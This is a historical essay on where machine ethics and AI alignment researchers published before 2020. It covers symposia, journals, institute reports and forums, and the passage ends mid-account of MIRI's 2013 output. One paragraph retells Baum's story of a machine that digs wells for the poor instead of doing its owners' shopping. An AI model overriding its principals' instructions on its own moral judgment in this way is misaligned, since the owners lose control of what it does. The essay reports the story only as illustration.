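# Where Machine Ethics and AI Alignment Worked and Published Before 2020, and Why Their Literatures Stayed Apart

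## What machine ethics and AI alignment are, and how research gets published

Machine ethics and AI alignment are fields of research on how to make artificial agents behave well. Machine ethics researchers try to give a machine ethical principles, or a procedure for making ethical decisions, that it can use to guide its own behaviour. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what people intend or value. Before 2020, machine ethics researchers worked mostly in universities and published in journals and at symposia and robotics conferences. Alignment researchers worked mostly in independent institutes and published much of their work themselves, in reports and on blogs and forums.

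### Machine ethics

Anderson and Anderson, a computer scientist and a philosopher, edited the essay collection *Machine Ethics* for Cambridge University Press. In it, they define the field by distinguishing ethics for machines from ethics for people who use machines. The latter is a branch of ordinary applied ethics, in which the machine is a tool and its user is responsible for using it properly. Ethics for machines puts the principles, or a way of finding them, in the machine, so that it can act responsibly when nobody is steering. They illustrate the difference with a vacuum cleaner that someone pushes around a room and a Roomba that moves around the room on its own.

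The need for such principles grows with the number of situations that designers cannot foresee. A cash machine can do only a few things, so its makers can build in safeguards against each way it could go wrong. This is harder to do for a robot that looks after old people. The Andersons describe a demonstration video of a robot that does little more than give reminders. It asks a patient whether she has taken her medicine, asks to see the empty pillbox and then lectures her, while a relative watches online. Even this robot raises questions of paternalism and privacy.

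Machine ethics researchers disagree about how much ethics has to be built into a machine. The philosopher James Moor separates implicit ethical agents, whose designers program them to avoid bad behaviour, from explicit ethical agents, which work out the best action for themselves. An explicit agent would represent its situation, list the actions open to it and assess each by an ethical theory, much as a chess program assesses moves. Susan Leigh Anderson calls the explicit agent the ultimate goal of machine ethics, partly because such a machine could justify its actions by citing a principle. Some contributors to the same book reject that goal because they do not want machines to make ethical decisions at all.

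### Friendly AI and alignment

An earlier name for alignment was "Friendly AI". Yudkowsky (2001) used the term in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* for the production of actions that benefit people and do not harm them, by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He was employed by the work's publisher, the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Because his definition also covered far more advanced systems, and he expected that machines might pass the human level quickly, he ruled out any safeguard that depends on the machine being unintelligent or believing something false. He defined friendliness by outward behaviour and did not require a copy of human friendship inside the machine.

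The word "aligned" came into use at the end of 2014, when Soares and Fallenstein (2014) applied it to a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. Their paper, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, was MIRI's research agenda. It sets out three problems: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Only the second is close to the Andersons' question. Soares and Fallenstein found more workable research questions on the first problem, designing a reliable agent whatever its goals, than on either of the others. Their topics there include decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty.

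It is unclear who coined the term "AI alignment". In a forum thread, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, one participant reports that MIRI's drafts used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and "aligned AI" by 20 November, and recalls that the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested the word. Another participant asked Russell, who said he had not coined the term. According to a second thread, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, the term became popular only in 2018, when a newsletter and then the Alignment Forum, a site for research discussion, adopted it. Anyone searching for alignment work from before 2014 has to use other terms.

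Writers still often use the names "machine ethics" and "AI alignment" interchangeably, as Vishwanath and Slavkovik observe in their 2025 position paper, *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* They say that machine ethicists embed ethical theories in AI, while alignment researchers develop techniques to make AI agents behave as people intend, and often take their values from political philosophy and social consensus. The reference to social consensus fits alignment in 2025 better than it fits the 2014 agenda, which is mostly logic and the theory of agents.

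The difference between moral behaviour and intended behaviour is older and more fundamental. Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, illustrates it with a story in which humanity discovers the one correct moral theory and builds it into every machine. The Jones family sends one of these machines to do the weekly shopping, and it never comes back. According to the theory, a machine that can either buy groceries for a comfortable family or dig wells for the poorest people should dig the wells. The machine has acted ethically but has failed to do what its owners wanted. Baum traces the worry about machines with the wrong purpose to a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, long before either field had a name.

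AI ethics is a third field, which studies the social harms of AI, such as bias, and the duties of those who build and use it, such as accountability. Later studies, such as Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), often compare AI ethics with AI safety, so their results do not carry over directly to machine ethics.

### Kinds of venue

A venue is any place where researchers make their work public. Venues differ in who can reject a submission and how much acceptance counts afterwards. Before 2020, the customs were roughly as follows, though individual cases varied a good deal.

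| Venue | Who decides | How long it takes | Who reads it | Credit in a university career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | An editor, on the advice of outside reviewers | Months to a decision; often a year or more to print | Specialists in the discipline | High, and highest in philosophy |
| Reviewed conference | A programme committee, on the advice of reviewers | A few months from a fixed deadline | Computer scientists | High in computer science, low in philosophy |
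| Symposium with light review | The organisers, sometimes on an abstract alone | Days to a few months | Mostly the people who attend | Low |
| Edited book | The book's editors, who often invite the chapters | One to three years | Scholars and students, often from several fields | Moderate in philosophy, low in computer science |
| Institute report | The author's own institute | As long as the writing takes | People who already follow the institute | Little |
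| Preprint | The author, after a basic check by the server's moderators | Days | Researchers who follow the server | Little until a reviewed venue accepts the paper |
| Blog | The author | Minutes | The blog's followers | Almost none |
| Forum | The author; readers then vote and comment | Minutes, with comments within hours or days | Members of the forum | Almost none |

Peer review, the assessment of a work by other researchers before a venue accepts it, separates journals and reviewed conferences from other venues. A journal's reviewers can ask for changes and then read the paper again, sometimes more than once. A conference committee has a fixed deadline and usually gives one verdict, so a rejected author waits for the next conference. Symposium organisers mainly want a good discussion, and they can accept work in progress that a journal editor would send back. They still reject some papers.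 The organisers of the 2005 symposium on machine ethics turned one down and offered its author a poster instead, as the author complains in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*.

MIRI's publication list, which records earlier versions of many papers, gives some idea of the delays. A paper by Critch on a theorem in logic was a preprint in 2016 and appeared in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. "Cheating Death in Damascus", on decision theory, is listed under 2017 and appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. "Racing to the Precipice", a model of competition to build AI, was an institute report in 2013 and appeared in the journal *AI & Society* two years later. These gaps cover more than review, since they include rewriting, any rejections elsewhere and the journal's queue, but they show how much later the papers reached people who waited for the journal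 versions.

MIRI's 2014 agenda passed through four kinds of venue. The institute released it as a report on 23 December and announced it on its blog in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), which linked to the preferred place for discussion. In a thread on the forum LessWrong, *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a reader pointed out a missing full stop on page 3 and doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced machine intelligence existed. A reply said the error had been corrected and addressed the objection. Such comments can be as searching as a reviewer's, but authors don't have to satisfy them before publication, and no editor vouches for the commenter's competence.

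By June 2015 MIRI had revised the agenda for inclusion in a book, *The Technological Singularity*, and put the new version online. The book came out in May 2017, twenty-nine months after the original report. People who followed MIRI had read the text long before then, but the book gave it a publisher's name and made it easier for others to find.

Preprints also let researchers share work quickly. In computer science they mostly accompany reviewed publication, since many authors post a paper while they wait for a conference's decision. Roytburg and Miller left preprints out of their count of papers because including them would have counted some works twice, and because preprints have not been reviewed. Some papers appear only as preprints. "Functional Decision Theory", for example, which Yudkowsky and Soares posted in 2017, has no other venue in MIRI's list.

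### What philosophers and computer scientists reward

Academic status is the standing a researcher gains among academics from university posts, degrees and peer-reviewed publications. Committees that hire and promote philosophers look first at journal articles and books. They give conference talks little weight, since organisers often choose talks from abstracts and print no proceedings. Computer scientists value conference papers most. Reviewers read each paper in full, committees at the leading conferences reject most submissions, and the accepted version counts as the finished publication. A journal article with longer proofs or more experiments may follow, but a computer scientist can build a career with few journal articles.

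MIRI's publication list reflects both customs. "Cheating Death in Damascus" is listed as a journal article that had earlier been presented at a philosophy workshop. "Safely Interruptible Agents", by Orseau and Armstrong, is listed as a paper at the 2016 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, with no later journal version. Roytburg and Miller's sample, though from a later period, also suggests that much of the field's research is published at conferences. They drew on twelve conferences and no journals, and still had 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 to filter.

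Machine ethics needed both philosophers and computer scientists. The Andersons wrote that ethicists and AI specialists would have to develop a common language and respect each other's expertise. When a philosopher and a computer scientist wrote a paper together, publishing it in a journal did more for the philosopher's career, while publishing it at a major conference did more for the computer scientist's. A symposium let them meet on equal terms but earned both little credit. Researchers at independent institutes had no university promotion committee to satisfy, but a record of peer-reviewed papers could still help those who hoped to move to a university or persuade academics.

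### Two meanings of "technical report"

Both communities published technical reports, but they meant different things by the term. At the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a technical report was a collection of papers from a workshop or symposium. The association described these papers as generally preliminary and wrote that the reports "do not constitute formal publication". For example, Technical Report FS-05-06 contains the papers from the 2005 machine ethics symposium, though the symposium's organisers had approved each one.

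A technical report from an alignment institute was usually a single work by the institute's researchers or their collaborators, numbered by the institute. No outside organiser or editor had to accept it. MIRI's agenda, for example, was number 2014–8. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute at Oxford University that worked on AI risk among other subjects, had its own series from 2008. According to FHI's *Archived Papers* page, some papers were "too brief, technical, or far from the mainstream interest" for a journal.

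The same label on two publication lists could therefore refer to a paper that had passed a light outside review or to one that had received none. Neither carried the credit of a journal article. The label also does not reliably show where a work was finally published, since some reports, such as "Racing to the Precipice", later became journal articles or book chapters. AAAI has since changed its practice, and its *Archives* page lists the 2026 symposium papers as proceedings with the serial and book numbers of a formal publication.

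### The question and three explanations

Machine ethicists and alignment researchers both wanted artificial agents to act well, but up to the end of 2019 they built largely separate literatures. One explanation is that reviewers rejected alignment work, and researchers without the usual degrees and university posts struggled to have their ideas considered. Another is that alignment researchers chose to stay out of academic publishing because they judged that it took too much time and limited their freedom too much for what it brought. A third is that the two groups had different training and asked different questions, and each published where it could find readers able to judge its answers.

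## Where machine ethics researchers worked and published

Most machine ethics researchers before 2020 were philosophers or computer scientists with posts in their own disciplines. They had no specialist journal, and very little of their work appeared at the main AI conferences until 2016.

### Scattered papers before 2005

Mitchell Waldrop called for "a theory and practice of machine ethics" in *AI Magazine* in 1987, apparently the first use of the name, according to Wikipedia's article on machine ethics. Danielson called the subject "artificial morality" in 1992, and Allen, Varner and Zinser called it "computational ethics" in 2000. In *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser estimated that only about two dozen works on the subject existed in 2004. Muehlhauser had recently left a job in IT to write about Friendly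 AI, and had read most of the machine ethics literature as an outsider.

Early machine ethics researchers mostly published in the venues of their own disciplines. Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed a moral version of the Turing test in "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent", published in the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. Coleman's "Android Arete", on virtue ethics for computational agents, appeared in *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2001.

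Computer scientists who built programs published in their own discipline's venues. Ashley and McLaren presented Truth-Teller, which compares cases about whether to tell the truth, at a European workshop on case-based reasoning in 1994. McLaren's later program, SIROCCO, takes a new case in engineering ethics and searches for the relevant provisions of a professional code and for similar past cases (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, 2020). It appeared in 2003 in *Artificial Intelligence*, a leading journal of the discipline. A philosopher who read only philosophy journals would have missed both programs.

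The group that later organised the field also started at a workshop. In 2004 Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen presented two programs at an AAAI workshop on agent organisations. One of them, Jeremy, follows Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. For each person whom an action would affect, it multiplies the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (from 2 to −2) by its duration and its probability. It then adds up the results for everyone:

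total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

Jeremy recommends the action with the highest total. The other program, W.D., uses the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of duties, where a stronger duty can override any other. The user enters how much each possible action satisfies or violates each duty, and W.D. picks the action with the highest weighted sum.

### The 2005 symposium

In November 2004 the US National Science Foundation awarded the University of Hartford a grant for the project "Towards Machine Ethics". Michael Anderson and Armen were among the investigators, according to TREA's copy of the award record, *SGER*. The group held the AAAI Fall Symposium on Machine Ethics in Arlington, Virginia, from 3 to 6 November 2005. It was the first meeting of researchers on how to build ethics into autonomous systems, according to EPFL's copy of a Wikipedia article.

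AAAI lists the Andersons and Armen as co-chairs. Michael Anderson worked in computer science at Hartford and Susan Leigh Anderson in philosophy at the University of Connecticut. AAAI held the symposium alongside others that autumn, including some on technical subjects such as problem-solving assistants.

The organisers wrote that it was time to add an ethical dimension to at least some machines. They thought this research could ease people's fears of autonomous machines and expose problems in existing ethical theories. They invited people from many disciplines because they wanted the field to agree on common goals and a research agenda.

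The proceedings contain 19 papers and a preface, according to the contents list from AAAI (2005). The table below groups the papers based on their titles and what later authors wrote about them. Some could go in more than one row.

| Kind of paper | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 10 | The nature of machine ethics, Asimov's laws, duty-based and utilitarian ethics for machines, technology as a carrier of morality |
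| Implementation with logic or past cases | 2 | A formal logic of obligation; lessons from Truth-Teller and SIROCCO |
| Implementation with learning or statistics | 3 | Learning how to weigh duties, neural networks that judge moral cases, a statistical "safety valve" |
| Robots | 3 | A utilitarian household robot, social robots, the ethical status of autonomous robots |
| Law | 1 | The legal status of a nonbiological machine |

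More than half of the papers were philosophical. Six described a program or a design for one, if Cloos's Utilibot counts. Utilibot was a household robot that would use probabilities to choose the action with the highest expected utility. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe it as closer to a realistic thought experiment than to a working machine.

The organisers had rejected a paper by Bill Hibbard, who later complained in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* that every paper on implementation used logic except Guarini's, on neural networks. He was exaggerating, since Utilibot and the statistical safety valve did not rely mainly on logic, and Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, described another contribution as a learning model that uses duties to decide questions of informed consent. But he was right that the proceedings contained no paper on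 reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties.

The contents list does not give the authors' departments, so the balance between disciplines is harder to establish than the balance between subjects. The three co-chairs included a philosopher and a computer scientist. Allen, Wallach and Smit, who wrote one of the theory papers, came from Indiana University, Yale University and a consulting firm. Duffy, who wrote the paper on social robots with Joue, was later at a digital media institute at the University of East London. These affiliations are too few to count by department, but they show that the participants came from more than two kinds of workplace.

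### From the symposium to magazines and books

Eight months later, the subject reached a much wider technical readership when *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, a magazine of the IEEE Computer Society, published a special issue on machine ethics in July/August 2006. Several contributors had spoken at the symposium. Moor expanded his paper on the nature and importance of machine ethics and added "difficulty" to its title. Guarini wrote about training neural networks to classify moral cases.

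Allen and colleagues introduced engineers to the field by asking what a driverless train's computer should do if five workers stood on one track and a child on the other. Many teams build the parts of a modern system, so nobody may fully understand how the whole will respond to a new situation. The system would therefore need some ability to assess its own options. They argued that neither engineers nor philosophers could solve this problem alone, because engineers had no clear specification of moral behaviour to work from and philosophers had rarely asked whether a machine could compute their theories.

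The Andersons reported on the field twice in 2007, for different readers. In *Minds and Machines*, a journal read by philosophers of computing, they summarised and assessed the symposium in ten pages. In *AI Magazine*, which AAAI publishes, they made the case to AI researchers for explicit ethical agents and described a program that had derived an ethical principle from examples of correct judgments. They advised researchers to start with medical ethics, where long discussion of real cases had produced more agreement than in other areas.

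Books followed, including Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* (Oxford University Press), which most authors date to 2009 and some to 2008. It was the first book on the subject that many later researchers cited. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) credits it with the term "artificial moral agent", although Allen, Varner and Zinser had used the term in the title of a 2000 paper.

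Cambridge University Press published the Andersons' collection *Machine Ethics* in 2011. The book gave some earlier work a more prominent venue. For example, Pereira and Saptawijaya had presented their method for modelling moral dilemmas in logic at a Portuguese AI conference in 2007, and a version appeared in the book. MIT Press and Springer published similar collections over the next few years. Springer's *A Construction Manual for Robots' Ethical Systems* (2015) included chapters on several working or proposed systems.

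### The field's usual journals

A comment under Muehlhauser's post lists four journals as the usual places for "machine ethics aka Friendly AI": *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, *Minds and Machines*, *Ethics and Information Technology*, and *AI & Society*. It also lists twelve leading researchers, at least eight of whom had taken part in the 2005 symposium. The twelve include Yudkowsky, although he worked at the Singularity Institute and had not published his best-known papers in any of the four journals.

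*Ethics and Information Technology* published the widest range of work. A 2005 paper by Allen, Smit and Wallach divided methods into top-down (applying an ethical theory), bottom-up (learning from experience or examples) and hybrids of the two. Tolmeijer and colleagues still used this division fifteen years later. The journal also published system designs, such as Turilli's (2007) method for translating ethical principles into requirements and then into protocols for a computer system. Some contributors doubted the project. Himma (2009) argued that a moral agent needs consciousness, and Hew (2014) argued that foreseeable technology could not produce artificial moral agents.

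*Minds and Machines* leaned towards the philosophy of mind and agency. In 2004 it published Floridi and Sanders's "On the Morality of Artificial Agents", which separates accountability from responsibility. On their account, a machine can be morally accountable for an action if it is the source of the action and the action can be morally assessed. It would also need the right intentional states to be responsible. This distinction let philosophers discuss machines as moral agents without first settling whether machines have minds.

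*AI & Society* published work on how AI fits into human life. In 2008 it published Wallach, Allen and Smit's paper on top-down and bottom-up models of human moral faculties, which they had presented under almost the same title at the 2005 symposium. Researchers could therefore publish a symposium paper in a journal while keeping its question and most of its argument.

The list is a fair guide to the field's philosophical work but a poor guide to work on building systems. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite twelve works from those four journals, seven of them from *Ethics and Information Technology*. Only three of the twelve describe a system in enough detail for their survey.

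The literature on whether machines themselves deserve moral concern was even more dispersed. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021), a review of that work, found its material in 105 journals. *Ethics and Information Technology* had the largest share, at only 9% of the items, followed by *AI & Society* with 4%. Machine ethics papers appeared in the same journals, and a newcomer could not learn either subject by reading a single journal.

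### The 2012 congress

Symposia continued to bring the disciplines together after the first AAAI meeting. In July 2012 AISB, a British society for AI research, and IACAP, an international association for computing and philosophy, held a joint congress at the University of Birmingham for the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. The organisers of one two-day symposium there, "The Machine Question", wanted philosophers, AI scientists and robotics engineers to attend, according to ISPR's *Call* (2012).

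The organisers came from a department of communication at Northern Illinois University and from computer science departments at the universities of Bath and Sussex. Two of them, David Gunkel and Joanna Bryson, were neighbours in a Chicago apartment building in 1986. They got back in touch two decades later, when they found they disagreed about whether an AI could be a moral subject.

The proceedings contain 13 papers and four posters, including Ruffo's *The robot, a stranger to ethics* (2012). Many of the papers are about what people might owe to machines. Gunkel defended the rights of machines, and Basl argued that we should not yet care about machines as moral patients. Other papers are about who is responsible when a military robot kills. The Andersons gave the keynote talk for the congress's ethics track. Machine ethics at this congress was largely moral philosophy, with less on how to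 program a machine than at the 2005 symposium.

AAAI also continued to host small meetings, including workshops on AI and ethics in 2015 and 2016. *Ethical and Moral Considerations in Non-Human Agents* (2016) contains the papers from one of its spring symposia, on subjects such as ethics for dialogue systems, liability, and the generation of stories with a moral.

### Robotics venues

Roboticists had a separate starting point. Veruggio presented "The Birth of Roboethics" at a workshop of the IEEE's robotics and automation conference, ICRA, in Barcelona in 2005, according to a reading list from Georgia Tech. At another ICRA workshop two years later, Scheutz and Crowell (2007) discussed the social and ethical implications of autonomous robots in *The Burden of Embodied Autonomy*. Roboethics overlaps with machine ethics but also covers the duties of robot designers and users.

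Roboticists who wrote about ethics for their colleagues tended to focus on existing or near-term machines. *Bringing Ethics into the Design and Use of Robots* (Łichocki, Kahn and Billard, 2011), published in *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine*, discussed topics such as responsibility for a robot's actions. It left out sentient robots, robot rights and robots capable of annihilating humanity, and referred readers to other works on those subjects.

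Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, brought machine ethics closer to the design of real robots. He proposed an architecture for lethal military robots that would obey the laws of war and the US Army's rules of engagement. Its "ethical governor" blocks lethal actions that those laws or rules forbid. Another part can tighten the robot's constraints during use, and a third advises the human operator about responsibility.

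Arkin first published this project as a 117-page university technical report in 2007. In 2008 he presented one part of it at a conference on human-robot interaction and another at the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities). He released the remaining part as another technical report. In 2017, Shim, Arkin and Pettinatti presented a different version of the governor at ICRA's main conference, for a robot that mediated between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers.

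Alan Winfield, another roboticist, tested ethical behaviour in physical robots. In an experiment he published with Blum and Liu in 2014, two robots moved around a space with a hole in the floor. One played a human, and the other had to decide how to stop it from falling in, using an internal simulation to predict the consequences of each action it could take. The team presented the work at a conference on autonomous robotic systems.

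The experiment led to papers in two other kinds of venue. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield published a version of it at the 2015 AAAI workshop, with a language for building such simulations and a way to formally check the resulting system. Vanderelst and Winfield then used two robots to study a similar choice and published the results in *Cognitive Systems Research*. All three papers belonged to one line of research, but each reached specialists in a different subject.

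### Where the papers on working systems appeared

Tolmeijer and colleagues made the most careful attempt to collect the field's papers on implementation. They searched eight databases for the word "implementation" together with any of seven names for the field, got 706 results, and kept 37 after removing unsuitable and duplicate items. They then checked these papers' related work and their authors' other papers until they found nothing new. The final set has 49 papers from 1994 to 2018, about two a year.

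They did not tabulate venues, but their reference list gives them:

| Venue | Papers |
|---|---|
| Conference proceedings | 17 |
| Journals | 16 |
| Workshops | 7 |
| Edited books | 5 |
| AAAI symposia | 3 |
| University technical report | 1 |

The 16 journal articles appeared in 14 journals, with two each in *Ethics and Information Technology* and *Cognitive Systems Research*. A comment under Muehlhauser's post lists four usual journals for machine ethics. Six of the articles predate that list, and two of those six appeared in a journal on it. The four listed journals published three of the 16 articles, while three journals that the comment associates with artificial general intelligence published four. A researcher looking for working systems would have done better to search by topic than to follow a few journals.

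Eight of the 49 papers appeared in robotics venues, five at conferences and three in journals. Others appeared at conferences on logic programming, cognitive science and multi-agent systems. This spread fits the authors' methods. Logical reasoning was the most common technique, and only about a tenth of the authors relied purely on learning.

These counts underrepresent philosophers because Tolmeijer and colleagues excluded theoretical papers, theses and complete books. They also kept only the most detailed account of each system, so the counts could miss earlier conference versions. Their set even includes a 2015 workshop paper by Stuart Armstrong, who worked at FHI. Still, they followed citations as well as searching databases, so the choice of search terms is unlikely to explain the pattern.

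### What university venues gave the field

The founders held university posts before machine ethics existed as a field, so they didn't owe those posts to it. But the posts gave them salaries while they worked on an unusual subject, and their universities could receive public research money. Hartford received its grant a year before the symposium, when almost nothing had been published under the name "machine ethics". Allen, Torrance and Bryson could also publish on machine ethics as part of their existing careers in philosophy or computer science.

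Universities also offered access to students and libraries. There is little direct evidence of how many students worked on machine ethics, but outsiders noticed the advantage. In the comments on Muehlhauser's post, one person advised the Singularity Institute to give most of its literature research to postgraduates "or a non-university equivalent". Another suggested having volunteers with university access download the papers. A third had lost access to journals after leaving university.

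Formal venues also made the work easier to find and cite years later. Tolmeijer and colleagues found three quarters of the papers in their final set in library databases. The set includes two papers from the 2005 symposium, held fifteen years earlier. The symposium volumes were harder to find than journals, though, since the search of AAAI's library produced only four results.

Regular publication also helped researchers build on earlier work. Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents and the division of methods into top-down and bottom-up both became standard, and later authors could cite a fixed version of each. This shared vocabulary, which both critics and supporters adopted, may have been the most useful result.

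### What these venues cost

The field stayed small. Muehlhauser said in 2011 that he had read about 80% of the machine ethics literature, which would have been impossible for one person in most areas of AI. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, a defence of the field, described its research in 2019 as still in its infancy. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, also calls it "not a very large area of research". None of these sources measures readership, but the field probably had few regular readers at any one venue, since it had few authors and many venues.

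The scattering also made it harder for researchers to learn from each other. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe separate clusters of researchers working on norms for groups of agents, logical versions of ethical theories, and machine learning. Members of each cluster tend to confirm one another's assumptions and have little contact with the other clusters. The field had no benchmarks or agreed tasks, so authors could not easily compare their systems. The common research agenda the organisers had wanted in 2005 had not emerged.

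Publication was often slow. Wallach, Allen and Smit's 2005 symposium paper did not appear in *AI & Society* until 2008. Davenport's "Moral Mechanisms" was a poster in Birmingham in 2012 and an article in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2014. Tolmeijer and colleagues date GenEth, the Andersons' program for analysing moral dilemmas, to 2014, but the article they cite for it came out in 2018. *ACM Computing Surveys* received their own survey in May 2019 and published it in December 2020, although a preprint had been available since January 2020. A magazine with a guest topic could be much faster, as the special issue of 2006 was.

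Machine ethics was also nearly absent from the main AI conferences for most of the period. Six of the survey's 49 papers appeared in the main proceedings of AAAI, IJCAI or AAMAS, three leading conferences on AI and multi-agent systems. By the survey's dates, five of these were among the 20 papers from 2016 to 2018, and only one was among the 29 earlier papers. That one, a 2008 AAAI paper, describes a program that combines moral rules with calculations of utility. None of the 49 appeared at NeurIPS or ICML, the leading machine learning conferences.

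## Where alignment researchers worked and published

Before 2016, most alignment research came from two small institutes: the Singularity Institute in California, which became MIRI in 2013, and FHI at Oxford University. A new centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and two companies, DeepMind and OpenAI, then began to produce much of it. Early researchers posted documents on their own websites and discussed them on mailing lists. From 2013, MIRI issued numbered reports and set up a research forum. After 2015, researchers published more papers at conferences and on preprint servers, and moved their discussion to a larger forum.

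### 2000 to 2012: websites, mailing lists and book chapters

The Singularity Institute began in 2000 and consisted of Yudkowsky alone until 2004, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*. It then took on more people, but by 2006 they spent most of their time on outreach, and this continued until early 2013. The outreach included a public conference called the Singularity Summit and Yudkowsky's long series of essays, "The Sequences". The institute produced few papers in these years partly because few people there were doing research.

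Some of the discussion is older than the institute. Yudkowsky published a first version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" in 1998, and the Singularitarian mailing list opened on 11 March 1999, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Mailing list subscribers could send an argument to the whole list and get replies the same day, but people who didn't subscribe were unlikely to come across it.

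The institute published Yudkowsky's two main early works on Friendly AI, *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), without journal peer review. The second proposes that an advanced AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be, as far as their wishes would then agree. Muehlhauser noted in *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* that Yudkowsky had not written the 2004 paper for a journal, but thought a rewritten version could eventually go to *Minds and Machines* or *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, two of the journals that published machine ethics.

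Yudkowsky and his colleagues contributed to academic books. A shortened version of his 2008 paper "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" became a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, a peer-reviewed book from Springer. The institute's staff wrote two more chapters, including "Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics", and one of its research associates co-wrote a fourth. The book came out in 2013, a year or two after they had written the chapters, according to MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014). A commenter on Muehlhauser's post wrote that Yudkowsky's earlier papers had appeared in "academic volumes that almost nobody buys".

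Work on decision theory was even harder for outsiders to follow. By about 2005 Yudkowsky had developed timeless decision theory, which deals with cases where other agents can predict an agent's choice, but he did not write it up in much detail until 2009 and 2010. In March 2010 the institute held a workshop on the subject for about fifteen to twenty people, some of whom continued the discussion on a mailing list. MIRI credits that list with much of the later progress on such theories, most of it made by people it did not employ, such as Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev. The list was closed to the public, though its members also posted on LessWrong, the institute's group blog.

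These researchers could write publicly on LessWrong, but they shared it with people who had come to discuss human rationality and many other subjects. Anyone who knew to look there could find the posts on decision theory.

MIRI later described its public research on Friendly AI from 2000 to 2012 as a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three "somewhat technical" papers by Peter de Blanc and Daniel Dewey. This is a very small output for thirteen years, even though the list leaves out private work and essays for a general audience.

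FHI gave some researchers a base at the University of Oxford. They could publish as Oxford academics as well as in the institute's own report series, so independent and university research were never completely separate. FHI's best-known member, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, popularised the "paperclip maximizer" in a 2003 philosophy paper, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. The thought experiment concerns an AI that pursues the goal of making paperclips at the expense of everything people care about.

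In 2011 Muehlhauser wrote that the Singularity Institute, unlike almost every other research institute of its age, had "no publications in established peer-reviewed journals". His claim did not cover FHI, chapters in academic books or conference papers, which he distinguished from articles in mainstream journals. He believed the institute's thinking on the most important questions was ahead of machine ethics, and he wanted academics to read its work. He had already been accepted as a visiting fellow there and soon became its executive director.

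### 2013 to 2015: reports and workshops

In early 2013 MIRI's leaders decided that they had done enough outreach and made technical research the institute's main activity. Muehlhauser's impression was that MIRI made about as much public progress on Friendly AI that year as in the previous thirteen years combined.

Much of this research started at workshops. In November 2012 four researchers spent a week together and produced the main result of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic". MIRI then held five workshops in 2013. The first lasted three weeks and had twelve participants, five of whom stayed for all of it. The others each lasted a week and had eight to thirteen participants. FHI hosted the November workshop at Oxford. That workshop and the last one, in December, led to seven technical reports.

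Thirty-five researchers took part in at least one of these workshops. Fifteen had doctorates: nine in mathematics, four in computer science, one in cognitive science and one jointly in philosophy and computer science. Only three held a university post at assistant professor level or above. MIRI described most participants as graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and independent researchers. It wanted to attract more experienced people, partly because they would know how to write up results for peer review.

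Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's paper on "tiling agents" shows how a report could develop through a workshop. An AI that can rewrite itself or build a successor needs a reason to trust the new version. But a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove its own consistency. If the AI and its successor reason within the same system, the AI cannot prove that everything its successor proves will be true. Yudkowsky brought a draft on this problem to the April workshop, revised it heavily in response to the discussion, and released it in June 2013. The participants had criticised it closely, but no independent editor had decided whether to publish it.

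The paper took about two months of researchers' time, so MIRI tried a less time-consuming method for its next open problem. Yudkowsky explained the problem in a Facebook group, and Robby Bensinger worked with others to turn the explanation into posts for LessWrong. The first, "Building Phenomenological Bridges", appeared in December 2013.

MIRI also studied how AI might develop and what people could do about it, and explained earlier research of this kind. Its own count for 2013 gives an unusually detailed picture of where this work went:

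| Kind of publication | Number | Review outside MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with experts | 16 | None |
| Short analyses on blogs | 14 | None |
| Longer analyses on blogs | 9 | None |
| Papers that MIRI published itself | 4 | None required |
| Papers written for journals | 4 | By the journals; two decisions were still pending |
| Chapters in *Singularity Hypotheses* | 4 | By the book's reviewers |

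Only eight of the 51 items were meant for outside review. The count does not measure how researchers divided their time, because it weights an interview and a long paper equally. An interview took a few hours of staff time, while a longer blog analysis took 10 to 60 hours.

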